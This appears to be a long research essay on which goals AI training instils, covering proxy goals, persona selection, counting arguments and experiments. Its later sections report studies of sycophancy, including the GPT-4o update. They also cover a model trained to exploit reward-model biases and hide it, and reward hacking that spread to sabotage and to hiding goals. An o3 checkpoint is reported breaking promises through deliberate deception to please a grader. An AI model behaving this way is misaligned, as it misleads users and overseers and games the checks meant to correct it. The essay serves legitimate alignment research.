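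Other scoring habits could produce other preferences. The rater who approved breezy advice about moles might teach a model to like a confident tone. A company that scored its chatbot by how long users stayed might teach it to like long conversations. Only the liking for long conversations requires someone or something to talk to, since text that nobody reads could satisfy a liking for a confident tone.

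Kokotajlo gives an example of a taste that doesn't involve people. An AI spends the early part of its training playing thousands of computer games, many of which display a score, and so comes to like making scores go up. Later it does office work, and someone adds a shiny score counter to its workplace chat. The AI gets distracted trying to make the counter rise, even if it knows the counter has nothing to do with its training.

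An AI might also come to value things that are useful for almost any task. Learning new facts and gathering resources often help, so the AI might become curious or start to want resources for their own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that human feedback can encourage this kind of mistake. A reward meant to reflect what people want often also reflects their beliefs about how to get it. For instance, a rater might rate a business plan higher for raising a lot of money, even though she cares about money only for what it can do. Marklund and colleagues construct a simple example in which even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to severe misalignment.

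The analogy with our taste for sugar is open to dispute. One reason is Barnett and colleagues' point that evolution could act only through the genome. Another is that our ancestors liked sweet things long before anyone had the concept of a calorie, whereas a language model is like someone who has read a book on nutrition before their first meal. Such a learner could come to value nourishment directly, although its knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will.

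Barnett and colleagues prefer a more encouraging comparison, with upbringing. As Kokotajlo observes, most people aren't devoted to their own reward circuitry. They care about their reputations, their careers, honesty and making the world better, presumably in part because pursuing these things has tended to be rewarding. An AI could likewise pick up some good values during training. Unlike evolution, developers can also test whether a model will pursue a proxy when it no longer serves the intended goal, and change the training if it does, though they have to think of the right test.

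The analogy also leaves open how strong a taste would be. Hunger is a powerful drive that most people can satisfy cheaply today, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) uses it as a model for how developers could treat an AI's unintended preferences. On this view, the danger comes from incentives that make getting around the developers the best way to satisfy a preference, so the AI has less reason to do that if developers satisfy the preference themselves. But people didn't stop at satisfying hunger; as they became more capable, they found stronger ways to please the same taste. A commenter on Turner's later post pointed out that nearly all food has become more palatable and rewarding than it was before the twentieth century.

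A more direct objection is that the intended goal also correlates with high scores, so training could instill it as easily as a taste for agreement. Cotra accepts that a drive to help people would have increased reward early in training, and that this makes it likelier than a random goal such as making paperclips. But so would many other drives, such as to understand the world, to finish tasks quickly, or to do things that would make no sense to us. She thinks it would be strange to expect the helpful one by default.

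Cotra's reply shows that training could produce drives other than the drive to help, but we can't infer how likely each one is from the number of alternatives. Developers describe helpfulness in words that the model already understands, and nobody describes the incomprehensible drives. The model might also acquire several drives at once, such as a wish to help people and a desire for their agreement. When these conflicted, the AI's behavior would depend on which was stronger.

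### Goals that come from text

A preference for predictable text is one of the less plausible proxy goals, even though pretraining rewards a network for predicting text well. An AI with this preference would choose a page of one repeated letter over anything a person would write. Turner argues that training can strengthen a motive only if the motive has already helped. Trying to make text easier to predict doesn't help during pretraining, because the network can't choose its text and the next document arrives however badly it predicts the current one. The preference might still develop during reinforcement learning, when the model continues from its own words.

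Training could also give an AI a goal that odd inputs satisfy better than real human messages do. Suppose a pattern of activity inside a network responds to grateful users. Pretraining shaped that pattern using real text, so it didn't determine how the pattern responds to text no one would write. A meaningless string might trigger it more strongly than any real message of thanks, just as visual noise designed for the purpose can make an image classifier report an animal with near certainty. If the AI's goal is to make the pattern active, it will prefer the meaningless string. That goal would not involve people, even though their writing helped shape it.

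Turner mentions a related possibility, an AI that searches for the input that its particular reward model scores highest. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss an AI that cares about the patterns of its own internal activity that accompanied success, and they compare these patterns to human happiness. The main reason to doubt that an AI would have such goals is that it can detect something without wanting its detector to go off. Most people who love their friends wouldn't swap them for a drug that produced the same feeling. Defenders of the reply can say that some people would, and that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI's goal is about gratitude rather than its own response to gratitude.

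A much more serious possibility is that the model absorbs a character from human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic post that compares a language model to an actor or author. If the assistant is a kind character, the model could take real concern for people from human text, rather than a taste for approval or for words that sound kind. This counts against the pessimists' reply, because human data would then supply the motive that they say we shouldn't expect.

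Human text could also supply worse goals. Kokotajlo suggests that a model which learns to play an AI might take its goals from science fiction and other stereotypes about how powerful AIs behave. He cites a preliminary experiment in which training on documents about reward hacking made models more likely to hack rewards. Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of good AI characters to the training data, which makes sense only if the characters in that data influence the model.

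The other worry is that later training might spoil a good character. In Kokotajlo's illustrative story, fine-tuning first gives a model roughly the role its developers wanted, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The model then goes through a great deal of reinforcement learning on long tasks, where honesty sometimes gets in the way. It may stay committed to honesty but with a looser idea of honesty that allows convenient phrasing. Or it may come to put helpfulness above honesty. It may also start flattering people and gathering resources in order to help, and after thousands of repetitions do both without that reason.

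As Kokotajlo says, it is an open question whether reinforcement learning overrides what a model learns from text. Mallen and Shlegeris find that today's models stay fairly close to their pretrained behaviour, but they expect pretraining to have less influence as developers train models harder on scores. If they are right, concern for people learned from text is most likely to last in the models trained least on scores, which are unlikely to be the most capable.

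### The AI Goals Forecast

Few people have estimated how likely these possibilities are. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland did so in the *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanied their scenario *AI 2027*. They estimated the goals of Agent-3, a fictional AI of 2027 that can do the work of human research engineers. Its developers have automated nearly all of its scoring and spend about 95% of their research effort on making it more capable.

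The forecast considers six hypotheses about which goals would feature prominently in an accurate account of Agent-3's behaviour:

| Hypothesis | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals in its written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| The goals its developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
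| Proxies and instrumentally useful goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Each column adds up to far more than 100% because the same AI can have several prominent kinds of goal. All three forecasters gave at least an 80% chance that Agent-3 would have different goals in different circumstances. Kokotajlo compares this to a company with a humanitarian mission that mostly pursues profit but rules out anything that blatantly conflicts with the mission. Similarly, an AI could pursue reward most of the time but follow its specification whenever the specification was explicit.

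The forecasters disagree most about reward. Kokotajlo's probability that it would feature prominently was ten times Larsen's. None of them put proxies and instrumentally useful goals below 50%. A character absorbed from text belongs under "other goals", along with any conclusions the AI reaches by moral reasoning, so we can't tell how likely they thought such a character was. Kokotajlo gave his highest rating to an unintended version of the specification or the developers' intentions, which could include an AI that cares about people in a distorted way. He tentatively names himself as the champion of this hypothesis in *What goals will AIs have?*, a version of the list from a month earlier.

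These are rough guesses made in April 2025 by three people who describe themselves as extremely uncertain. They are useful mainly as evidence that people who had thought hard about the same imagined training process could still disagree by a factor of ten about how likely it was to produce a reward-seeker.

The forecast also doesn't cover whether a goal that involves people requires them to exist. A substitute, meaning anything other than an ordinary living person, might satisfy such a goal. The table below gives the role of humans in each goal and the substitutes that could satisfy it.

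| Goal | Role of humans in it | What would satisfy it without them |
|---|---|---|
| A high recorded score | They, or graders they set up, produce the score | An overwritten score |
| People's approval | They hold the favourable opinion | Simulated raters who always approve, if the goal counts them as people |
| Acting as if graders were still scoring | The AI predicts what they would like | The AI's own stored idea of a rater |
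| Agreement | They are the ones to agree with | A program that states opinions |
| A confident tone | They liked it in training | Confident text that nobody reads |
| Long conversations | They are the other speaker | Another chatbot |
| A rising counter | None | Any counter that keeps rising |
| Knowledge or resources for their own sake | Something to study or use | Other things to study or use |
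| Predictable text | They wrote the training text | One letter repeated forever |
| Odd inputs | They wrote the text that shaped the AI's responses | Meaningless strings |
| The aims of a kind character | It cares how their lives go | Nothing, if the concern is for actual people |
| The aims of some other character | Rivals, tools, an audience or nothing | Depends on the character |

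## Does a model's understanding of human values make it likelier to adopt them?

Before anyone rates a language model's replies, the model has been trained on millions of pages in which people comfort, cheat, advise and neglect one another. It has some concept of kindness, of harm, and of what a frightened person wants from a reply. The critics' best answer to the pessimists starts from the idea that if pretraining has already supplied these concepts, ratings may only need to select a goal about people rather than build one from nothing.

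Pope points out that natural selection couldn't have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model, by contrast, presumably has a concept of human values throughout the training that shapes its goals.

Pope also argues that the more examples of a tendency the data contains, the more easily developers can instil it. Yudkowsky has asked how anyone would get an AI to copy a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope replies that there are roughly no examples of people duplicating strawberries, but a great many of people acting on human values. (There are also a great many of people acting on greed, so ratings still have to do some of the work.)

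Simplicity may favour the intended goal too. Suppose a rater approves a reply that tells the man to see a doctor. Training strengthens whatever in the network produced that reply. The text the network has just processed includes the man and his fear, but not the rater. To aim at her score, the network would have to represent her and predict what she would approve, and it would arrive at much the same reply. If training favours the simpler way of producing that reply, it favours the goal of helping the man over the goal of getting a high score.

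### Wentworth's window

John Wentworth made a version of this argument in *Alignment by Default* (2020), not to be confused with the Cosmos Institute's essay of nearly the same name. He imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It predicts everything they do, so in a sense it contains their values, but it has no separate representation of those values for a machine to pursue. Similarly, a simulation of every molecule in a forest has no separate representation of the trees. But real neural networks often do represent trees separately, with a single neuron, or a simple pattern across a few, that becomes active in response to them.

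Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a concept that keeps only the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to anyone across the valley, because noise wipes out their effects on the way. A network can't track every molecule, so it needs summaries like this. He thinks people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values.

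Wentworth assumes that ratings are only a proxy for what people want. But a network that already represents human values can predict the ratings fairly well from that representation, and with luck it won't go on to learn a more accurate way to predict them. It would then be using human values as a proxy for the ratings, even though its developers meant the ratings to be a proxy for human values.

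For a model's understanding of human values to lead it to adopt them, the ratings must be accurate enough for the model to learn that human values predict them, but too noisy for it to learn how the raters actually decide. Wentworth warns that there may be no ratings that meet both conditions. If a rater favors replies with a confident tone, the second condition fails once the model has seen enough of those replies to learn her bias. If her mistakes were random, both conditions could still hold.

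Wentworth, who argued for this approach, put its chance of success at 10–20% if the network does represent human values simply, and at about 10% overall in the short term. He thought it would most likely fail because of the developers' trial and error. If they keep whichever AI seems to do what they want, they select for the appearance of doing it. The approach attracted him because an AI with a basically correct model of our values could help to design its successors without passing on ever-larger mistakes.

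His argument has another weakness. A network that has read enough to represent human values will also represent what people say about those values, and what a doctor, a priest or a crowd worker would call good advice. Those concepts may be just as simple, and they match the ratings better because a rating is something a person says.

### Counting goals

Pessimists often use counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Yudkowsky argues this way when he counts the ways to sort images into smiles and everything else. Another counting argument is that training will probably miss the goals compatible with our survival because they are a tiny fraction of all possible goals.

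Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly targeted the argument that AIs will probably become schemers because so many different goals would lead to scheming. They parodied it using arithmetic. Researchers had trained a network on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and the number of ways to answer them all while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways give nonsense on the remaining problems, so a counting argument would predict that the network learned nonsense. But networks trained this way also correctly answer problems they haven't seen.

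Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that training can reach bad solutions by deliberately training networks to fail on new examples. Some of these networks were almost perfect on the training data but did no better than chance on new examples. They were often very similar to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer anything about the probabilities of possible outcomes by counting them unless training is equally likely to produce each one, and it plainly isn't. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

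Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain's reward system might inform AI design, replied in a comment beneath the essay that a sensible count gives simpler possibilities more weight. Such a count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add, since the rule for addition is much simpler than a list of arbitrary answers. But he thinks it still predicts bad goals. A specification with only the words "the goal is", and the rest left to chance, is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". The shorter specification would also do well in training if the AI can plan, because an AI with almost any goal can work out that it should give the right answers for now.

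This is a good reply to the parody, but it assumes that an AI stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it, and that this machinery would pursue any goal it was given. Belrose and Pope doubt that training builds anything like that, because machinery that could serve every possible goal takes more resources than machinery specialised for the task at hand. Byrnes grants that deception takes extra computation, and says that counting arguments are negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons to rule out an AI that knows its situation and schemes.

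Even an AI that searches for high-scoring plans might not scheme to raise its score. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it generated vastly more plans, they say, it would find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the administrators. But this system filters another model's suggestions, so we can learn little from it about an AI that understands why the score is low and can plan to change it.

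The addition example is also limited. The one simple rule that fits the sums is the rule the developers want, but at least two simple rules fit the ratings (helping the person and pleasing the rater). We can't tell from a preference for simplicity which one the network will learn. The comparison with a million monkeys relied mostly on inferring from the number of bad goals that a good one is very unlikely, and the parody does show that this inference is invalid.

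Belrose and Pope would say that the choice between the two rules is partly unreal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots. Belrose and Pope answer that selection only has to produce frogs that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to encounter, and that an AI that behaves this way is aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice." That may be enough for frogs, but the approval-seeker and the carer could behave alike only while people remain the easiest source of approval, and a very capable AI is likely to encounter situations in which they aren't.

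### The alien actress

Understanding a value is different from holding it, just as a good con artist can understand trust better than most people without being trustworthy. Zack Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) presents this argument in a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and the more hopeful Simplicia. Doomimir says, "The genie knows, but doesn't care." He imagines someone capturing an intelligent alien and forcing her to act in a play. She might learn her part perfectly, but her character's obedience in the script would be no reason to think she won't rebel after the show.

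Simplicia replies that the alien had goals before she learned her lines, whereas a network begins with none and gets whatever goals it has by fitting data. Her example is a small network that trained on 80% of the problems in addition modulo 59, where the numbers start again from zero after 58, and then got the rest right. She sees no reason to think of it as a genie that does arithmetic only while someone is watching. Doomimir says we should want an AI that works with us the whole way, so that we never have to outwit it. Simplicia thinks massive pretraining on how humans do things is the way to get one.

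Simplicia has the stronger argument about pretraining, since nobody has explained where the actress would come from. But reinforcement learning could give a network goals later. Simplicia also concedes that goals about people can go wrong. In her example, a servant who enjoyed taking her orders might use magical mind control to make her bossier.

Doomimir argues that an AI planner powerful enough to fool a human judge would also learn to fool a language model judging its plans. Some people hope to use a language model's knowledge of human values by giving it this role, but knowledge held by a separate judge does not change the planner's goals.

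### How a concept could become a motive

The critics therefore need to explain how a value that a network understands could come to drive its behaviour. The persona selection model is one explanation. According to Marks and colleagues, training on a reply makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, so we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what that character is like. A caring person would notice the man's fear and send him to a doctor, so training on such a reply should strengthen a caring character, including habits that no rater has scored. The same reasoning would explain why models that learn to write insecure code can become hostile in general.

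Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect training to work through characters. First, many developers think that post-training, the stage after pretraining, mostly draws out abilities the network already has. Second, if a network can already simulate thousands of people, training has little need to build a new kind of agent from scratch, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. Anthropic's shorter statement, *Persona selection model*, adds that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like.

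This is a serious reply to the actress argument, because it makes adopting a value part of learning to play the character. But the character may not account for everything the AI does. Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. At one, the network works like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own. At the other, the network is a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the character for its own reasons. They are unsure where real models fall between these.

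In one intermediate case, a goal about feedback could coexist with a character who cares about people. Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep users talking. The network might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that holds the user's attention. Each character might sincerely wish the user well without wanting attention, but the system as a whole would still pursue it. Marks and colleagues expect this switching mechanism to be crude, with an aim that developers could predict from the training. It could still be a problem, because making the characters kinder wouldn't remove it. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* (2026) concludes that the effect of an alignment method depends on how much of the model's behaviour its persona explains.

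Pessimists can accept this whole account and still argue that later reinforcement learning will override the character. Marks and colleagues agree that this could happen. Networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from human characters. They think the risk would be greatest if developers trained AIs on tasks unlike anything in human writing, such as directly running hundreds of scattered factories. But they hadn't found the persona selection model any less useful in 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. *Alignment will happen by default* (2025) similarly reports that models have stayed nice, if somewhat naive, as reinforcement learning has increased. These impressions are some evidence against the claim that a little more training would destroy the character,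 but much weaker evidence against the approval-seeker hypothesis, since an approval-seeker would also be nice.

The pessimists' other reply is that pretraining gives the network a concept of the grader too. The argument from simplicity assumed that the text mentioned the person to be helped but not the rater, and in much recent training the reverse is true. A coding task may show the tests but never mention anyone who needs the program. Passing the tests is then the simpler goal, because helping a person requires the network to infer someone the task doesn't mention. Which goal pretraining makes easier to learn therefore depends on the task.

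### Approval as a human drive

A goal that starts as a wish for approval may change into a different one. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), Byrnes proposes that the human brain has an innate source of reward that he calls Approval Reward. When you talk to your friend Zoe, you feel good if she seems pleased with you and bad if she seems annoyed. Later, you also feel this way when Zoe isn't there and you only imagine what she would think.

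Byrnes uses this to explain much of ordinary life. He thinks someone saving up for a car is rewarded straight away, because they feel proud of saving and can tell their friends about it, even though they seem to be putting up with something unpleasant for a reward in three months. Most people also take pride in following norms when nobody is watching, because they wanted to impress their friends and idols and came to hold the values those people admire.

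If AIs worked like this, an AI that sought approval might come to care about people. But Byrnes argues that reward doesn't normally have this effect. If you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following a rule, he expects the robot to want you to notice it following rules, so it might still break them when you can't see. Approval Reward, by contrast, responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, so you can feel ashamed of a scheme that nobody else will discover.

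Human feedback looks more like the button, because it scores the reply and not the motive behind it. So the human case gives little reason to think that ratings alone would turn a wish for approval into concern for people. Human text is more promising. People who feel pride and shame wrote most of it, and a model that learns to imitate them may pick up some of both. Ratings could then strengthen a character who already takes pride in being honest. This part of Byrnes's account therefore supports the human-data objection, but the support comes almost entirely from the text.

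Byrnes accepts that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. He takes no position on whether this would last as they became more powerful, because he doesn't expect them to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities. That expectation is harder to hold now that language models do original research, and it means he doesn't address the case that matters most for this dispute, that of more powerful language models. He expects AGI to come from reinforcement learning agents that work more like the brain. They would lack Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. He also thinks Approval Reward is incompatible with the idealised agents of much alignment theory, which maximise some measure of value.

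In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist debating what might happen if programmers did manage to give an AI such drives. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught. An AI so capable that nobody could catch it might not have this deterrent, and if it wanted our admiration, it could brainwash us into adoring it. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and that this gives them no reason to brainwash the cartoon character, who doesn't exist.

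The pessimist suspects that people need occasional contact with others who might catch them out, and that absolute power corrupts people who lose that contact. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The example is weak because, as Byrnes admits, Lee's power was never absolute. A reader of the December post described a more worrying case, in which they had replaced the imagined people whose approval they sought with a fictional character of their own choosing, and now felt proud of doing selfish things. This is only one anecdote, but an AI that could edit its own workings could make such a swap much more easily.

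### What each side predicts

The two sides should expect the order of training to have different effects. If later training mostly selects among characters, then the characters in a model's early training data should matter a great deal, including the good AI characters that Marks and colleagues want to add. If reinforcement learning overrides the character, those additions should matter less the longer reinforcement learning continues. Pessimists who worry about the grader should also expect a model to be more likely to aim to satisfy its graders if it learns how they work before it has a settled habit of helping people.

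Both sides expect larger models to understand people better, so kinder advice from a larger model doesn't support either side. They disagree about cases where the rater is predictably wrong and the model can tell. Belrose and Pope note that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, which suggests that a larger model should need fewer ratings to learn what the developers meant. On Wentworth's account, a larger model should also spot the raters' weaknesses sooner, and so leave the window sooner. Doomimir's actress hypothesis is harder to test because it predicts good behaviour at every level of ability until rebellion would succeed, so good behaviour in weaker models isn't evidence against it.

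The clearest disagreement is over how much the share of reinforcement learning in a model's training matters. Byrnes thinks an AI that gets its abilities by imitating people may also get their motives, but he expects one that finds out for itself what works to be ruthless. He should therefore expect that, of two equally capable models, the one that got more of its abilities from reinforcement learning will care less about people. The persona selection model implies that the kind of task matters as well as the amount of training. Long training on work that a decent person might do could leave the model's character largely intact, while much less training on work that no human character has ever done might not.

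## What do experiments show about the goals that training produces?

Experiments measure what a model does, but a model can do the same thing out of habit or in pursuit of a goal. A habit here means a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation, whatever the response achieves. A goal is a tendency to choose whatever action the model expects to bring about a particular result. A commuter who drives to his old office the week after his company moves is following a habit. If he were pursuing his goal of getting to work, he would drive to the new office.

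We can test a model in a similar way, by changing its beliefs about what leads to a result and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Finding a new way to get the result, one that nobody rewarded, is also a sign of a goal. The difference between a goal and a habit matters here because only a goal gives an AI a reason to look for substitutes, such as by building something easier to flatter than its users.

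*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues for describing models by the computations that influence their actions and that particular contexts can switch on. On this view, a model could have many habits and several goals, and the situation would determine which of them it acted on.

### Cheese, coins and flattery

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often went to the corner anyway. In a platform game, another agent learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

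The mouse could find its way to the corner of a maze it had never seen, so it hadn't memorised a series of turns. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network of this kind and found eleven channels (groups of artificial neurons) that tracked the cheese. By editing these channels, they could partly steer the mouse. They concluded that it had several goals, which took over in different contexts. But the network had no concept of cheese or corners before training, whereas a language model already has concepts of users and graders when reinforcement learning starts.

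In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found that all of them were sycophantic across several kinds of task. When a user questioned a correct answer, one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also analysed a set of human preference ratings and found that agreeing with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response a rater would prefer.

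So real raters make predictable mistakes, like the raters in the mole example. But ratings weren't the only cause of the sycophancy, since one model that the researchers followed through reinforcement learning was already sycophantic at the start. Models also learn from text in which people flatter each other. These results don't show whether the assistants were trying to win approval or had simply picked up a habit of giving way.

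### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it very sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later said that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked good by itself, but because OpenAI made them together, we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came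 from the new reward signal.

Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked fine, and people seemed to like the new model in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released the update.

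The incident casts some doubt on the hope that feedback from the people an AI serves will make it care about them. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from the users themselves, not from paid raters judging replies to strangers, and they still seem to have rewarded flattery. But a habit of flattering users would explain everything the model did, even if it had no goal of getting good ratings. Nobody showed that the model was predicting how users would rate its replies, or that it would have stopped flattering users who had started to rate flattery poorly.

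### A model that exploits its graders' biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to have a goal about its graders. They invented 52 biases for reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. They trained a language model on synthetic documents that described these biases as real discoveries, and rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which it had only read about. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

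The researchers then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could study the model's internals and its training data, and they found the answer, while the fourth could only talk to the model and failed.

The five held-out biases are the most useful part of this study, because a habit of adding chocolate can't explain why a model would exploit a bias that training never rewarded it for exploiting. The model had apparently learned a more general goal, something like "do what reward models like", and used its knowledge of reward models to decide what that meant. The study shows that a language model can have such a goal and hide it from people who talk to it, but not that ordinary training would produce one, since the researchers chose both the documents and the rewards to bring it about.

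### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a pretrained model, taught it about some ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning that they knew allowed these cheats. One cheat was to make a program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected.

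Around the same time, the model began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with research on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in about half of its responses. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave when acting as an agent.

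In the most informative experiment, the researchers told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The cheats and the rewards were the same, so a theory based only on which actions earned reward can't explain the difference. The persona selection model explains it fairly easily, because someone who cheats against instructions is more likely to be untrustworthy in other ways than someone who cheats with permission.

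This is some of the best evidence that a model's motives depend on what it has learned from text about the kind of person who acts a certain way. It supports critics of the indifference thesis, since the model's hostility looks human, but it offers them little comfort, because the motives that came with the cheating were deceit and sabotage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the remedy is incomplete, citing later work in which models given this kind of prompt still generalised badly.

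### Giving a model separate beliefs about graders and users

None of these studies shows whether ordinary training leads a model to follow its grader instead of the people it is meant to serve. When graders reward what users want, a model behaves the same way whichever it follows. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and OpenAI distinguished the two cases by changing a model's beliefs about what graders and users each prefer.

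The simplest way to do that would be to put the preferences in the prompt, and sometimes this works. In Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks a model for a random odd number, while what looks like stray metadata shows that a grader rewards even ones. The model disregards the user and answers 4. But other models treat such a conflict as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, did so and wrote code in the style users preferred. A model might do that because it cares about users or because it thinks the real graders want it to.

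The researchers therefore taught the models their new beliefs through further training. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents in many formats, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos. In one, a screencast script, OpenAI's graders favour list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. In others, users or OpenAI's leadership prefer for-loops, which do the same job step by step. The documents describe only what graders and people prefer and never show an AI acting on it, so a model can't copy the behaviour from them.

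At first the researchers taught each model about one party at a time, and this failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required list comprehensions. The model started writing them because it inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might adopt a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

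So they put the parties in conflict. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and another copy to believe the reverse. They then measured how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

rate when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

A model gets a positive score if it favors the grader, a negative score if it favors users, and a score of about zero if it ignores both or weighs them equally.

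They applied this method to four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint to compare graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law in pairs on three points of coding style, then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whichever party it was paired with. The balance between any two of the other three parties changed much less.

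The next experiment was about honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its coding task without that tool. Different motives predict different behaviour:

| What drives the model | Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
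| A habit of finishing tasks | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| A commitment to keeping its word | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
| A wish to do what its developers want | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
| A wish to satisfy the grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |
| Result for the early checkpoint | Broke it 40% of the time | Broke it 24% of the time |
| Result for the late checkpoint | Broke it 87% of the time | Broke it 9% of the time |

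The late checkpoint behaves much as we would expect of a model that wants to satisfy the grader, and its behavior fits none of the other motives. Changing its beliefs multiplied its odds of breaking the promise by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

In one transcript from the late checkpoint, which the researchers selected as one of the more striking, the model's reasoning cites the leadership's view that any broken commitment is a failure. It then considers whether the grader would pass an honest report that the task was impossible, and concludes that the grader would not, because the unit tests would fail. The model makes the promise, describes what it is about to do as explicit deception, and uses the tool.

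### Does the o3 result show a goal?

The late checkpoint passes the test that the commuter failed, because changing its beliefs about the grader changed its behavior. Reinforcement learning hadn't rewarded it for matching these invented preferences. A habit of breaking promises can't explain why it kept 91% of them once it believed the grader wanted honesty. It may still have a more general habit, such as looking for the marking scheme and following it, but that would already be quite close to a goal.

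A goal of satisfying graders can be limited to some contexts. Højmark and colleagues say a model may think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation, and their tests were mainly short coding tasks. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants approval for some other purpose. The tests don't show what either kind of model would do to get a high score if it could seize control of the grader.

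In these documents, the grader is a program, and the humans are the users and OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint tended to favor the grader over the humans when the two conflicted. Of our three hypothetical AIs, the checkpoint looks more like the test-passer than the approval-seeker. If so, automated scoring shaped its motives on coding tasks more than human ratings and human text did, as the pessimists would expect.

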